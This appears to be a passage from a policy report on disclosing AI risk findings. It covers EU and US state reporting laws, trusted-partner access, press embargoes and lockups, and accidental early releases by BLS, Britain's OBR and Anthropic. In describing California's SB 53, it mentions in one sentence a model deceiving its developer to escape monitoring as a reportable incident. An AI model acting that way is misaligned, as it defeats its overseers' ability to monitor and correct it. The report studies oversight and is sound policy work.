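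The version for the AI Office must be complete, apart from anything national security law requires the company to remove. That exception could become important for American developers, because if the US government classifies a model's score on its cyber benchmark, or the details of a nuclear test, the company can't send them to Brussels. The EU would then supervise the model without the most serious results. Companies that sign the code also publish a summary of the report, without commercially sensitive details, where the public needs it to assess or reduce risks.

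### State laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and any role that outside evaluators played. State officials get the report at the same time as everyone else, so for most results California applies the equal-access principle that statistical agencies follow.

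Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries partly fill the gap left by rules that apply only at launch, but each developer writes its own and the public doesn't see them, unlike the quarterly reports that Charnock and colleagues propose.

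Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. An alarming test result alone will rarely count. If an OpenAI test had shown that a model could attack a power grid, for example, this part of the law would not have required the company to tell anyone.

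Incident reports and the internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law, so journalists can't obtain them on request. The office may pass them to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but it must first consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

A developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is a good rule for any system card because readers can see that something is missing, and an auditor can later check whether the stated reason was honest.

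New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to SB 53. The two laws handle redaction and the confidentiality of reports similarly, but the RAISE Act allows only 72 hours to report an incident. A developer in both states will therefore have to meet the shorter deadline, despite the Frontier Model Forum's warning about premature reports.

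### The 2024 plan for coordinated disclosure

These channels developed separately. In 2024, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a single system in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*. They took the idea from cybersecurity, where researchers normally report a software flaw to the people who can fix it before making it public.

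In their plan, anyone who discovers that a model has a dangerous ability, such as the developer, an independent evaluator or an outside researcher, could report it to one coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would judge how serious and urgent the report is and pass it to the agencies that can defend against that threat, with biological and cyber findings going to different groups of specialists. These groups would then work with the developer on a response, such as better safeguards, a delayed launch or preparation for attacks.

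Parts of this now exist. CAISI is officially the industry's main point of contact for testing, which is close to the coordinator's role. The TRAINS Taskforce resembles the groups of specialists. Frontier Model Forum members share information about dangerous capabilities with each other. California must give developers and the public a way to report critical safety incidents.

Executive Order 14409 also created a clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, led by the Treasury. It coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, confirms them and helps distribute fixes. It is the part of the plan that responds to problems, but it covers only software. The clearinghouse can help fix a flaw that an AI model finds in a hospital's patient-records system, but it has no clear role in handling a finding that the model has become much better at discovering such flaws in general.

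Participation is voluntary, and the government believes the clearinghouse needs certain legal protections to work. Those protections were due for renewal by 30 September 2026, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026).

The largest gap is the lack of any duty to report a dangerous capability before it causes harm. People outside the developer who discover one also have no dependable way to report it to the federal government. An evaluator under contract to a developer may have signed a nondisclosure agreement that prevents it from warning the government. Congress is considering related measures, such as the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident. But that requirement would apply only after an incident, and the plan was mainly meant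 to prompt action earlier.

### One recipient or several

O'Brien and colleagues' plan depends on a central body to receive reports. A single recipient can learn to recognise a serious report, notice when two developers have found the same problem, and apply one secrecy rule. The developer also has only one call to make in an emergency.

Access lists are also shorter when fewer bodies receive the conclusion. Suppose each body lets 20 people see it, and each person has the illustrative 0.1% chance of leaking it. With one body, the chance of a leak is 2.0%. With five, 100 people see the conclusion and the chance is 9.5%. The real difference could be larger, because the developer can't inspect every recipient's security and an attacker needs to breach only the least secure one.

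But a central store is also a more valuable target. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could attract malicious actors. A single recipient might also lose its experts, as CAISI has, or bury a finding for political reasons when nobody else has the result and can object. Britain's institute and CAISI answer to different governments, so if both receive a finding, both would have to suppress it for it to disappear.

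The choice is easier if the parts of the result are shared separately. A few bodies could receive the judgement and the overall scores, which they need to act or object. Only one body would hold the transcripts and working exploits, and the others could ask to examine them on its premises. In the example above, 100 people might still know the judgement, but no more than 20 could leak an exploit. The developer's access log should also record when each body received each part.

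This arrangement can't cover nuclear results, which must stay with people who hold clearances, or the reports that state and EU law already require developers to send to particular offices. For the remaining results, the developer could name a lead recipient in advance and tell the other recipients who it is.

### Trusted partners and unfair advantage

Giving power grid operators and banks access to a dangerous model before its public launch can be a good idea, because they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before criminals get the same tool. But early access is also commercially valuable, and whoever chooses the partners decides who gets that advantage.

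*White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a government list of documents withheld from a public-records request, which gives some evidence of how trusted partners are chosen. The list includes 28 records, nearly all emails, that told AI developers which trusted partners were cleared for early access to a covered model. These records date from 25 June to 17 September 2026, so the system was operating before the framework was complete. The government justified withholding them partly by saying that the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office.

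A customer list is a poor guide to who most needs protection, though it is a convenient place to start because the developer already knows those firms and can give them access quickly. Elsewhere, the order says rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get help with cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Many of these organisations are unlikely to be major customers of an AI developer. A large bank that is a major customer could be secure weeks before a community bank that is not.

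The Federation of American Scientists points out that there are no public criteria for becoming a partner. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, such as one political party getting a new model before an election when its opponent does not. No evidence has emerged that this has happened, but an outsider couldn't tell if it had, because both the criteria and the partners' names are secret.

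Developers can gain an unfair advantage too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Companies that know how the review works can plan their launches around it, while those that don't may face unexpected delays or avoid the review because they can't tell what they would be agreeing to.

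Partners also make secrecy harder to maintain. A firm that gets early access to a covered model learns that the model exists, that it has crossed the government's threshold and roughly when it will launch. It can also run its own tests, producing results that no access list covers. Its staff should therefore be under the same trading ban as the developer's staff.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does, so that any firm could check whether it qualifies. A hospital network might then qualify because patients depend on its computers, whether or not it buys AI services. The government could publish the partners' names with the system card, unless a name would help an attacker. Britain's statistics office does the same for exceptions to its ban on early access.

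Many organisations need a warning more than they need access to the model. A small utility with no one on staff who could run a frontier model can still install a software update. If early tests show that a model is especially good at breaking into a common type of office software, the developer and the clearinghouse can get the software fixed and tell every user to install the update, without revealing which model found the flaw.

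## Briefing reporters before release: lockups, embargoes and breaches

Statistical agencies have given reporters figures early for decades, though a reporter, unlike a utility company, can't use an early warning to prevent an attack. Most people learn a new figure from the news, and a reporter with ten seconds to read a table will sometimes misread it. Under OMB's Directive No. 4, early access is meant to help the public understand the data at release and to make the first commentary more accurate.

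Early access also reduces the incentive to rush. The first outlet to publish usually gets the most attention, which tempts reporters to start writing before they have finished reading. If all outlets get the report together and can publish at the same moment, reporters gain little by not reading it all first.

### Half an hour in the Labor Department's lockup

Until 2020, reporters covering the jobs figures read them in a sealed room at the Labor Department, which includes BLS. The U.S. Department of Labor (2012) set out the procedure in rules that each reporter and bureau chief had to sign.

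Before the lockup began, reporters switched off their phones and left them in lockers, along with coats, bags, umbrellas and calculators. They could bring in only paper, and the department supplied the pens.

At 8:00 a.m. an official turned off a master switch, disconnecting the room's computers from the outside world. The reporters received the report on a disc and had half an hour to read it, write their stories and question the department's experts. During that time they couldn't leave or contact anyone outside, and the department had sensors that could locate any phone or wireless card that was switched on.

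At 8:28, staff led the television reporters outside to their cameras. The reporters could test a microphone only by speaking a code word from the department, and they could not talk or gesture to their own crews. Security staff detained any passer-by who strayed into the area. At exactly 8:30, an official turned the switch back on, the written stories went out, and the television reporters got the signal to speak.

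If a fire alarm sounded, staff would lead the reporters in the main room to a nearby memorial, where they would wait in silence until the embargo ended. The department ranked physical safety first, the security of the data second and the outlets' business interests third.

The U.S. Department of Labor promised to ignore outlets' political views when it gave out lockup seats, but it never guaranteed anyone a seat. On a call with news organisations in April 2012, it described the lockup as a "courtesy" that no law required (U.S. Department of Labor, 2012).

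### High-speed traders and the Sandia review

When the lockups began in the mid-1980s, reporters filed their stories by landline, according to Bloomberg. Within 25 years, some firms in the room were selling the numbers to traders whose computers bought and sold automatically. These traders could benefit from getting a figure even a fraction of a second early.

Over about four years, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the FBI and the department's Inspector General raised concerns that someone might be getting the data out of the room. The department asked Sandia National Laboratories, which helps protect US nuclear secrets, to examine the lockup. *CleanSweep Red Team Report* (Maruoka, 2011) describes how a team of five inspected the room, watched the release of 8 July 2011 and scanned for radio signals.

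The news organisations owned the computers and the lines that connected them to the outside, so the team could look at the computers but not touch them. This ownership was also the main weakness. Department staff could not tell what the machines were doing, so a hidden transmitter or a line that had been tampered with might have sent out a figure before anyone turned on the switch. The team recommended government-owned computers, no private lines, and lockers outside the room. It also suggested changing the rules on who could attend, because the underlying problem appeared to be the possible presence of algorithmic traders or their agents.

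The AP's report on the review, *Criminal probe led gov't to change release of data* (Wagner, 2012), notes that Sandia did not say anyone had leaked data. The department had limited the review to the press room, so Sandia's team left out BLS's own staff and computer systems, even though the team considered them the most likely sources of a leak.

In May 2012 the department withdrew access from a few firms that supplied high-speed traders but produced little or no original news. They included RTTNews and Need to Know News, which belonged to the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse. Gulino reported that two of three excluded firms had high-frequency traders as customers. The outlets that kept access disliked the new equipment rules. The press-freedom group RCFP reported that Matthew Winkler, editor-in-chief of Bloomberg News, said he was troubled by how far the government was restricting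 the press.

After the smaller firms were removed, traders could still buy data from some of the large news agencies. In January 2014 the Inspector General complained that paying traders had an advantage even without a leak. An outlet could load the figures into its system during the lockup and send them to those traders over a fast line at 8:30, while everyone else had to wait for the department's website to update. The Inspector General advised the department to find a way to eliminate this advantage or consider ending the lockups.

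The department agreed only that it was appropriate to consider ending the lockup for weekly unemployment claims. Eric Scott Hunsader, whose company analyses high-frequency trading, told Bloomberg that the lockup prevented leaks better than a website would, because hackers can break into a website and heavy traffic can overwhelm it. Both men had reasonable but different concerns. The Inspector General wanted the public to get the figure as soon as traders did, and Hunsader wanted nobody to get it before 8:30.

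### Two departments end early access

The Agriculture Department was the first to end reporters' early access. It had been giving six news services its main crop reports at 10:30 a.m. for release at noon. On 10 July 2018, it announced that from 1 August reporters would get the reports at noon, like everyone else (USDA, 2018).

The department's reason was that its data took about two seconds to appear on its website, while news services could send their own versions at noon over high-speed lines and advertised "ultra-low latency" feeds to clients. The department said there was evidence of trades worth millions of dollars in those two seconds, before anyone relying on the website could see the data. It inferred that traders were paying the news services for a head start.

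Reporters objected that the change would create a bigger gap between farmers and firms. Greg Horstmeier, editor-in-chief of the farm news service DTN, argued in its article *USDA Ends Report Access for Media* that farmers would now have to wait many minutes for an explanation, while any firm that could afford software to digest dozens of pages of data would be 10, 15 or even 30 minutes ahead of them.

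He had a point, because a farmer deciding whether to sell corn that afternoon gains little if traders compete fairly in the first two seconds, and may lose something if a clear explanation arrives late. In principle, the department could have kept the early access and opened the press lines a few seconds after the website updated. Officials told reporters they did not plan to invest in technology to close the gap, and that the cost of the pressroom had also influenced the decision.

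The Labor Department tried a compromise before it gave up its media lockup. In January 2020 the BLS commissioner, William Beach, wrote to news organisations that reporters could keep their 30 minutes but would have to work on paper, with no electronic devices in the room, and leave at 8:30 to file their stories (U.S. Department of Labor, *Changes to Department of Labor Media Lockup*, 2020).

Five outlets, including the AP and Reuters, asked the department to withdraw the plan. They expected delays and fewer chances to check facts with officials before publication, according to Jarwala (2020) in *Today's News & Commentary*. Beach postponed the ban twice, and it never took effect. On 20 March he suspended all lockups because of COVID-19, and on 3 June the department ended them permanently.

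Beach argued that the suspension had shown lockups to be unnecessary. The website had handled the April and May jobs reports, and news stories had appeared only slightly later than after the last lockup, and in at least one case earlier. This is good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about accuracy, since he gave no count of errors and had only two jobs reports to go on. Relying on the website also carries risks, as the accidental early release of inflation data in 2024 showed.

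### Whether anyone traded during the lockups

The complaints about speed do not show whether anyone traded on lockup information before its release. Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can information be locked up?*, looked for signs of such trading in futures on the S&P 500 share index. These contracts trade almost around the clock, in a market large enough for an informed trader to deal cheaply.

The test used on the British pound measured how far prices moved before a release. Bernile and colleagues measured which side was starting the trades:

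order imbalance = (buying − selling) ÷ (buying + selling)

If buyers start 60 trades of equal size in half an hour and sellers start 40, the imbalance is +20%. Bernile and colleagues subtracted the usual imbalance for days without an announcement. As in the test on the pound, they reversed the sign for bad news.

The sample ran from September 1997 to June 2013 and included 126 interest-rate announcements by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Of these, 25 were surprises, meaning that the rate differed from market expectations by more than an eighth of a percentage point. The sample also included 189 releases each of the jobs, consumer price and GDP figures. Between a quarter and a third of those were surprises, meaning that the figure fell outside the range of most economists' forecasts.

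In the half-hour before a surprise Fed announcement, the imbalance was 8.4 to 9.4 percentage points higher than before an expected one. Most of the informed trading took place in the last 20 minutes, and there was no sign of it in the half-hour before the lockup. Bernile and colleagues estimated that informed traders made between $4.5 million and $210.5 million in total. The range is wide because nobody can tell which trades were informed. They got the low figure by counting only the excess on one side of the market, and the high figure by assuming that an informed trader was on the right side of every trade.

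There was no such pattern before the jobs, consumer price or GDP figures. It therefore seems that information didn't leak early from the Labor Department's lockup, the one that had been investigated. But this doesn't address the Inspector General's complaint, which was about the moments after the release.

The Fed result is suggestive, but it rests on only 25 surprises. Bernile and colleagues found no official document giving the length of the Fed's lockup, so they assumed 30 minutes. They could not tell whether the information came from reporters or from insiders at the Fed. The early trading may also have come from skilled forecasters, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog considers plausible. Bernile and colleagues reply that skilled forecasters would also have traded before the lockup, when the market was more active, and ahead of other agencies' figures. The first argument is weaker because forecasters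 also have reason to wait until the last half-hour.

### Embargoes in science journalism

Science journals use embargoes instead of lockups. A journal typically sends reporters a paper a few days before publication, which gives them time to read it, interview the researchers and ask other scientists whether the finding is sound. Reporters can't conduct those interviews from a lockup, so an embargo is usually more useful for a long technical document.

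Some journalists criticize embargoes for letting a journal decide when its research becomes news and for encouraging dozens of outlets to run the same story on the same day. A reporter who depends on early copies may also hesitate to annoy the people who send them.

Embargoes fail for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not work for another. The simplest reason is an accident. On 20 March 2013, London's *Evening Standard* had an embargoed briefing on the British government's Budget, and someone at the paper tweeted its front page before the Chancellor, George Osborne, had begun his speech. The paper apologised and suspended the employee. A Treasury review later recommended that the government stop giving out the core of the Budget early, and every outlet lost its early access as a result.

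Embargoed material can be stolen even if no reporter makes a mistake. EurekAlert, a website run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, holds embargoed press releases from many journals and universities. In September 2016 an intruder obtained users' names and passwords and published two embargoed releases, and the association took the site offline. Holding so many releases in one place had made the site an attractive target, and a stricter agreement with reporters would not have helped.

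Sometimes a reporter breaks an embargo deliberately, believing that the reason for it no longer applies. On 7 May 1945, Edward Kennedy of the AP was one of 17 correspondents who watched Germany surrender at Reims in France. They had promised to publish nothing until the Allied command allowed it. The command then held the news until the next day so that the Soviet Union could stage a second surrender in Berlin. When German radio announced the surrender on the afternoon of 7 May, Kennedy concluded that the secret was out and that the delay was now political rather than military. He told a censor that he would no longer obey the embargo and phoned the story to London.

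The AP dismissed Kennedy, and many of his fellow correspondents were furious, having kept their promise and lost the story. In 2012 the AP's president apologised for how the agency had treated him. Kennedy did break his word, but the Allied command still held him to it after the same news had been broadcast to the world. A better agreement would have included a rule for that situation.

### Unfair terms set by the source

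A source can also abuse an embargo without anyone breaking it. In April 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offered selected reporters an early briefing on its plan to regulate e-cigarettes. To attend, they had to agree not to contact anyone outside the agency for comment until the embargo ended. The journalist Charles Seife described the arrangement in *Scientific American* in 2016, using records he had obtained from the FDA.

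The condition defeated the purpose of early access, because reporters had more time to write but couldn't use it to find out whether the FDA was right. As a result, the agency's own account dominated the first stories. The FDA's published media policy already had a better rule, which let reporters consult outside experts who agreed to keep the embargo.

An AI developer would have the same temptation. Suppose it concludes that its new model is safe to launch and briefs ten reporters the day before launch, on condition that they call nobody. The headlines on launch day would repeat the developer's judgement of its own product. By the time biologists and security researchers had read the system card, most readers would have stopped following the story.

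### The dispute at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

AI companies have already argued over a release date. The results concerned mathematics rather than dangerous capabilities, but the case shows that rivals with similar results to announce can end up in a dispute when the release terms aren't written down.

Several AI companies tested models on problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students, held that year in Australia. On Saturday 19 July, at about 6 p.m. local time, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. In the blog post *IMO 2025* (2025), one of the graders complains that this was within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Google DeepMind announced the same score the following Monday.

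People involved gave different accounts of what the organisers had asked for. Mikhail Samin, a critic of OpenAI's timing, wrote that companies cooperating with the IMO had met its representatives on 16 July and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes him but says the companies had agreed to wait until the Monday.

Joseph Myers spoke to the IMO's secretary general at the closing party. He reported in an online discussion, *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* (Jiang, 2025), that the jury and the coordinators, who mark the students' work, generally thought it "rude and inappropriate" for companies to announce so soon. The coordinators generally felt that companies should wait at least a week after the closing ceremony.

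DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said his company had respected the IMO board's original request that AI companies wait until independent experts had verified the official results and the students had received their acclaim. He said DeepMind then got permission to announce, and that IMO coordinators had graded its answers.

OpenAI had used its own graders, three former medallists. Its researcher Noam Brown said that the company had spoken to a board member before announcing, who asked it only to wait until after the award ceremony. Willison quotes Brown in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* as saying that nobody asked for a later date. According to Brown, the IMO had invited OpenAI about two months earlier to enter a version of the contest that used formal computer language. OpenAI had declined because it was working on ordinary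 language.

These statements could all be true, since a board member may have made one request while other organisers agreed something stricter with the companies present. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, written by a grader, says no formal agreement governed the AI companies' participation. On this evidence OpenAI broke no promise, though it could easily have asked more people what they wanted.

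The rush also threatened the quality of the results. Employees of another AI company took laptops to the celebration dinner and asked graders to mark their model's answers. IMO coordinators normally keep scores consistent by using confidential marking schemes and discussing the marks with each other. A grader at the dinner could give only a quick opinion, which a company might then describe as verification.

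The pressure to announce quickly was still there a year later. The 2026 closing ceremony was on 20 July, according to 任 (2026) in *2026年第67届国际数学奥林匹克（IMO2026）闭幕式举行*. Two days later, Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported a perfect score by a Chinese company's model. Huawei also claimed a perfect score, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The IMO may have agreed to this timing, but the students again had little time to celebrate before AI results were reported.

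A safety institute that tests several developers' models could face the same problem. It can embargo its own report, but a developer that has run a similar test can announce its score at any time. If the institute wants all results released on the same date, it should put that date in the testing agreement before any developer has a score to announce.

### Which AI results to embargo, and on what terms

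The remedy for a broken embargo is immediate publication, so a developer should give reporters early access only to material it could safely publish at once. This includes the finished system card, with its judgement, overall scores and general account of the method, and an outside evaluator's final public report. Both are long and technical, and reporters will explain them better if they have time to call experts.

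Some results should never go to reporters early:

- Working exploits, raw transcripts from cyber or biological tests, and details of flaws that nobody has fixed.
- Preliminary findings, which may be out of date by launch, as SecureBio's on GPT-6.2 Astra were.
- Results for a model with no launch date, because a promise to wait indefinitely gives the developer control over the news for as long as it likes.
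- Anything that a government has classified.

A one-day embargo is probably long enough for the rest. Reporters need more than the Labor Department's 30 minutes to read a system card, but each extra day gives more people more time to leak it. If 20 outlets each show the card to three people, and each person has the illustrative 0.1% chance of leaking it, the risk of a leak is about 5.8%. For a judgement that could move share prices, such as an unexpected "Critical" rating, the developer would do better to publish at once, as OpenAI did in August 2026.

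The terms should be in writing, and reporters should accept them before they receive anything. The one-page form that the U.S. Department of Labor (2012) had reporters sign is a useful model, because it named the promise plainly and referred to a longer set of rules for the details. For an AI result, the agreement should cover at least the following points:

- The exact documents under embargo, and the date, time and time zone at which it ends.
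- Freedom to consult outside experts who accept the same terms. The developer should also release its contracted evaluators from any secrecy clause that would stop them discussing their published findings.
- No right for the developer to approve stories, choose whom reporters interview or withdraw access because of critical coverage.
- A ban on trading or betting on the information, and on passing it to any part of the news company that sells data to traders.
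- An early end to the embargo for everyone if the information becomes public, whether through a breach, a theft or an announcement by someone else. The developer would then publish the full document immediately and notify every reporter on the list.
- Penalties that distinguish a careless post from a deliberate breach, and that apply to the outlet responsible rather than to everyone.

The developer should choose outlets by published criteria and name them afterwards, so that readers can see whether it invited only friendly ones. It should also post the system card on its website no later than the minute the embargo ends. Otherwise, readers could not check the first news stories against it, and an outlet with a fast data service could sell traders early access to the results.

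## Publishing at the set time: early releases and their causes

A developer can keep a result secret for weeks and then lose control of it in the last few hours by putting the document on its own website too soon. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Britain's budget forecaster and Anthropic have all made files public early since 2024. Anyone could access the files on the organizations' own websites while staff believed the files were still private, and none of the three blamed hackers.

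### Two minutes at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

After the Labor Department ended its media lockup in 2020, BLS relied on its website to give reporters, traders and the public its figures at the same time. On 15 May 2024, it planned to publish consumer prices and real earnings at 8:30 a.m. An IT contractor was due to start moving the files to the public server at 8:00. According to the Department of Labor OIG, the contractor started at 7:58, and the tables were on the website by 7:59.

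The copying software could run from 7:00 a.m., and once a person had started the process, one task copied files automatically. BLS had set its time lock to block that task only from 8:00 to 8:33, so the lock didn't stop the files at 7:58 but would have stopped them two minutes later.

A firewall should have stopped them anyway, because it was blocking the port (a numbered channel for network traffic) that BLS had chosen for the transfer. The old copying software could use only one port at a time, so blocking that port would have been enough. But BLS had finished replacing that software on 1 March, and when the usual port was closed, the new software looked for another and used that. BLS didn't know the new software could do this.

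BLS's testers had checked that the software worked when staff followed the release process correctly, but they had not done negative testing, which means deliberately doing the wrong thing to see whether the system prevents it. One IT specialist had mostly managed the changeover, and BLS had no support tickets to show that anyone had reviewed its effect on security. BLS told the auditors that it had been short of staff. A team appointed by the acting labor secretary to review the year's incidents also found that underfunding had held back the agency's technology (Swirsky, Arora and colleagues, 2024, *Report on Procedures and Practices for the Equitable and Timely Provision*).

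The auditors found that people accessed the data early through 72 internet service providers. There could have been more than 72 readers, since one provider can serve many people. Even so, few traders seem to have noticed.

BLS was slow to notice too. Swirsky and colleagues write that it identified the early release immediately, but according to the audit's timeline, an IT specialist found the files at 8:19, 20 minutes after they appeared. The specialist told a supervisor, who began investigating instead of emailing the account that BLS keeps for reporting breaches. The official in charge of publications heard nearly 30 minutes later, and the commissioner heard at about 8:55, 25 minutes after the figures became official. A phone call to the commissioner at 8:19 would have left 11 minutes to decide whether to release the figures to everyone immediately.

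BLS has since stopped the software from starting before 8:00 and blocked any copying to the public server before 8:30. The firewall now allows a single port and transfer method, and only at the scheduled time. BLS also reserves release work for federal employees and requires a colleague to review every software change. The 8:30 block is probably the most valuable of these fixes, because it works no matter when someone starts the process. The auditors had not checked the agency's 10:00 releases. When they told BLS this, it tested the safeguards for those releases too, and they worked.

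### A late figure and the "super users"

On 21 August 2024, BLS planned to publish a preliminary benchmark revision, a yearly correction to its count of jobs, at 10:00 a.m. It was attaching the revision to another report, so staff had to add one file by hand. A safeguard rejected the file because it still had the previous day's timestamp and had to have been modified within 90 minutes of the release. At 10:03 staff tried to post the related web files, but a time lock blocked them until 10:05. The revision appeared at 10:34.

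Both safeguards worked as BLS had set them to. But the testers' manual left out the special procedure for this release, so the testers didn't know the safeguards would block it. BLS had run into problems with the same announcement in three of the previous four years, but it had no backup plan because it classed the revision as an announcement rather than a press release.

From 10:01, people phoned and emailed to ask for the revision. Under an informal policy, staff who worked on the jobs figures could share information once its scheduled release time had passed. Supervisors therefore emailed the revision to customer service staff, who gave it to people who asked. This meant a trader who phoned BLS could learn the revision before it appeared on the website. The policy was harmless on a normal day, but it should have required staff to wait until the information was on the website.

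BLS had rehearsed a late release the day before, but staff still didn't follow its crisis plan, which requires them to alert the commissioner and other senior officials within five minutes. The acting head of publications heard at 10:23 but didn't tell senior leaders until 10:47. By then the figure was out, and those leaders had already heard about the delay from the Labor Department's director of public affairs. The plan dated from 2017, and BLS had overlooked it after its communications director left.

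BLS now publishes the revision as a separate news release, using its standard process. Staff must wait for an "all clear" message before discussing any new figure with outsiders.

The third set of disclosures happened by email in early 2024. A BLS employee sent unpublished explanations of how the agency calculated parts of the consumer price index to people at banks, investment firms and trading companies, whom the employee called "super users". The emails went to 19 people on 31 January, 7 on 15 February and 50 on 27 February. The first, about used car prices, went out two weeks before BLS published its explanation. The other two concerned housing costs and included text pasted from experts' internal notes, and the one on 15 February also contained a wrong conclusion.

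The auditors found no evidence that the recipients gained an advantage, and BLS said it kept no list of special users. But the term made it look as if BLS had favourites. The supervisor received a copy of each email but never saw a draft. A colleague spotted the 27 February email, and the supervisor had the employee retract it an hour and a half after it went out. The head of publications learned of the email from a Twitter post. Supervisors must now read draft answers to complex questions, and experts must label their explanations as internal.

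In June 2026 the auditors still wanted the testing procedures to refer to every document that describes a data release, since an incomplete manual had contributed to the August delay. They also wanted training for staff who work on consumer prices to cite the agency's order on restricted information, and they urged BLS to finish its revised crisis plan and practise it twice a year. BLS replied that it had already updated its testing procedures and had distributed and rehearsed the crisis plan. The auditors were right to stress regular practice, given what happened the day after the 2024 rehearsal.

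### The British forecast with a guessable address

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts that accompany Britain's Budget. Its main report, the *Economic and fiscal outlook*, also contains the details of the Budget, so the OBR publishes it only when the Chancellor finishes the Budget speech. On 26 November 2025, people could download it almost an hour before the speech began.

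Five days later, the OBR released the findings of a rapid inquiry, *Investigation into November 2025 EFO publication error* (2025), which ruled out a deliberate leak and blamed "systemic issues". A minister told Parliament that the inquiry had also found the problem was "not a new one", according to Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025).

The OBR ran its website on WordPress, a widely used publishing program. WordPress can keep scheduled material hidden behind a login, as the inquiry's adviser Ciaran Martin explains in The Stack's *OBR budget leak blamed on Wordpress*. But the OBR uploaded its files through an add-on called Download Monitor, which has its own settings. By default, the add-on hides a file's real address and checks each request against any restrictions.

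Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) investigated further and described what had gone wrong in *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026). Someone had switched on an option called "Redirect to file", perhaps to let readers open documents in their browsers or to help the site cope with heavy traffic. The option exposed each file's real address and required the upload folder to be readable by anyone. The add-on's documentation warned that users could then bypass its controls.

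Visitors still had to know the address, but it was easy to guess. The previous year's address had included "OBR_Economic_and_fiscal_outlook_Oct_2024", and the new one ended in "November_2025", according to the BBC (2025). Nation.Cymru reported that the OBR knew its addresses followed a pattern but assumed that the website's protections would keep people out. No one had tested that assumption.

Someone outside the OBR was repeatedly checking whether the forecast was available. Between the afternoon before the Budget and the upload, the website received 534 requests for the file. Of these, 520 came from four internet addresses with the same unusual browser signature. They arrived every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time, so they were almost certainly automated. At about 11:30, a web developer began uploading documents to an area that everyone involved thought was private. One of the four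 addresses got the forecast at 11:35:17.

Reuters published its first alert at 11:41, and another journalist told the OBR two minutes later. By then so many people were visiting the site that staff struggled to take the file down. They put a password on the website at 12:00, which didn't protect the file, and renamed the file at 12:07. Copies remained on Cloudflare, a network the hosting company used that stores copies of web files around the world. The OBR only partly succeeded in clearing them, and Cloudflare was still supplying the forecast at 4:16 p.m.

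The rapid inquiry counted 43 successful requests before the file was renamed. NCSC obtained fuller logs and found 20,547 complete downloads in the same period, and at least 24,701 in total. The OBR could not have produced the right number in five days, because it didn't own the missing logs and had to request them through its hosting company. Only 13 downloads came before the Reuters alert, so most readers probably looked for the file after hearing about it.

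The same settings had exposed the OBR's previous forecast in March 2025. NCSC found 16 successful requests while the Chancellor was giving the Spring Statement. According to HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026), Reuters has said that it saw the forecast early, and it began publishing alerts before the speech ended. The Treasury found no evidence that its own staff or the OBR's noticed. Comparing the times of the alerts with the time of publication could have revealed the flaw eight months before the Budget.

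Earlier forecasts may also have been exposed. The setting was probably in place by January 2023, but the logs went back only 12 months, so NCSC couldn't check further back. The OBR's web addresses were harder to predict before October 2024, so it thinks early access was less likely then.

The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned on the day the inquiry reported, as Westminster Brief's *OBR* (2025) records. NCSC considered switching off "Redirect to file" but judged this too risky, because a later software update could undo the repair and an administrator could still enter the wrong publication date. NCSC instead recommended publishing on GOV.UK, the government's central website, which departments already use to schedule sensitive documents. The Treasury published the March 2026 forecast there on the OBR's behalf. In its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), the OBR promises the same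 arrangement for future market-sensitive publications.

The Treasury therefore publishes the OBR's forecasts, which are used to judge the Treasury's own policies. The Treasury argues that this does not threaten the OBR's independence because it gives the Treasury no information it doesn't already have. A safety institute using a central government website could not always make that argument, because the site's administrators might be able to open results they would otherwise never see. Those administrators would therefore have to be on the access list.

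### Anthropic's draft announcement of Claude Mythos

In March 2026 an error in website settings revealed an AI model that Anthropic had not announced. Anthropic kept files for its website in a content management system that made each upload public unless someone set it to private. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the system contained close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had never published on its news or research pages. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve them without logging in.

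Many of the files were leftover images, but one was a draft blog post about a new model called Claude Mythos. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, found the material separately. *Fortune* asked Pauwels to assess it and told Anthropic about it on 26 March. The company then closed public access to the files.

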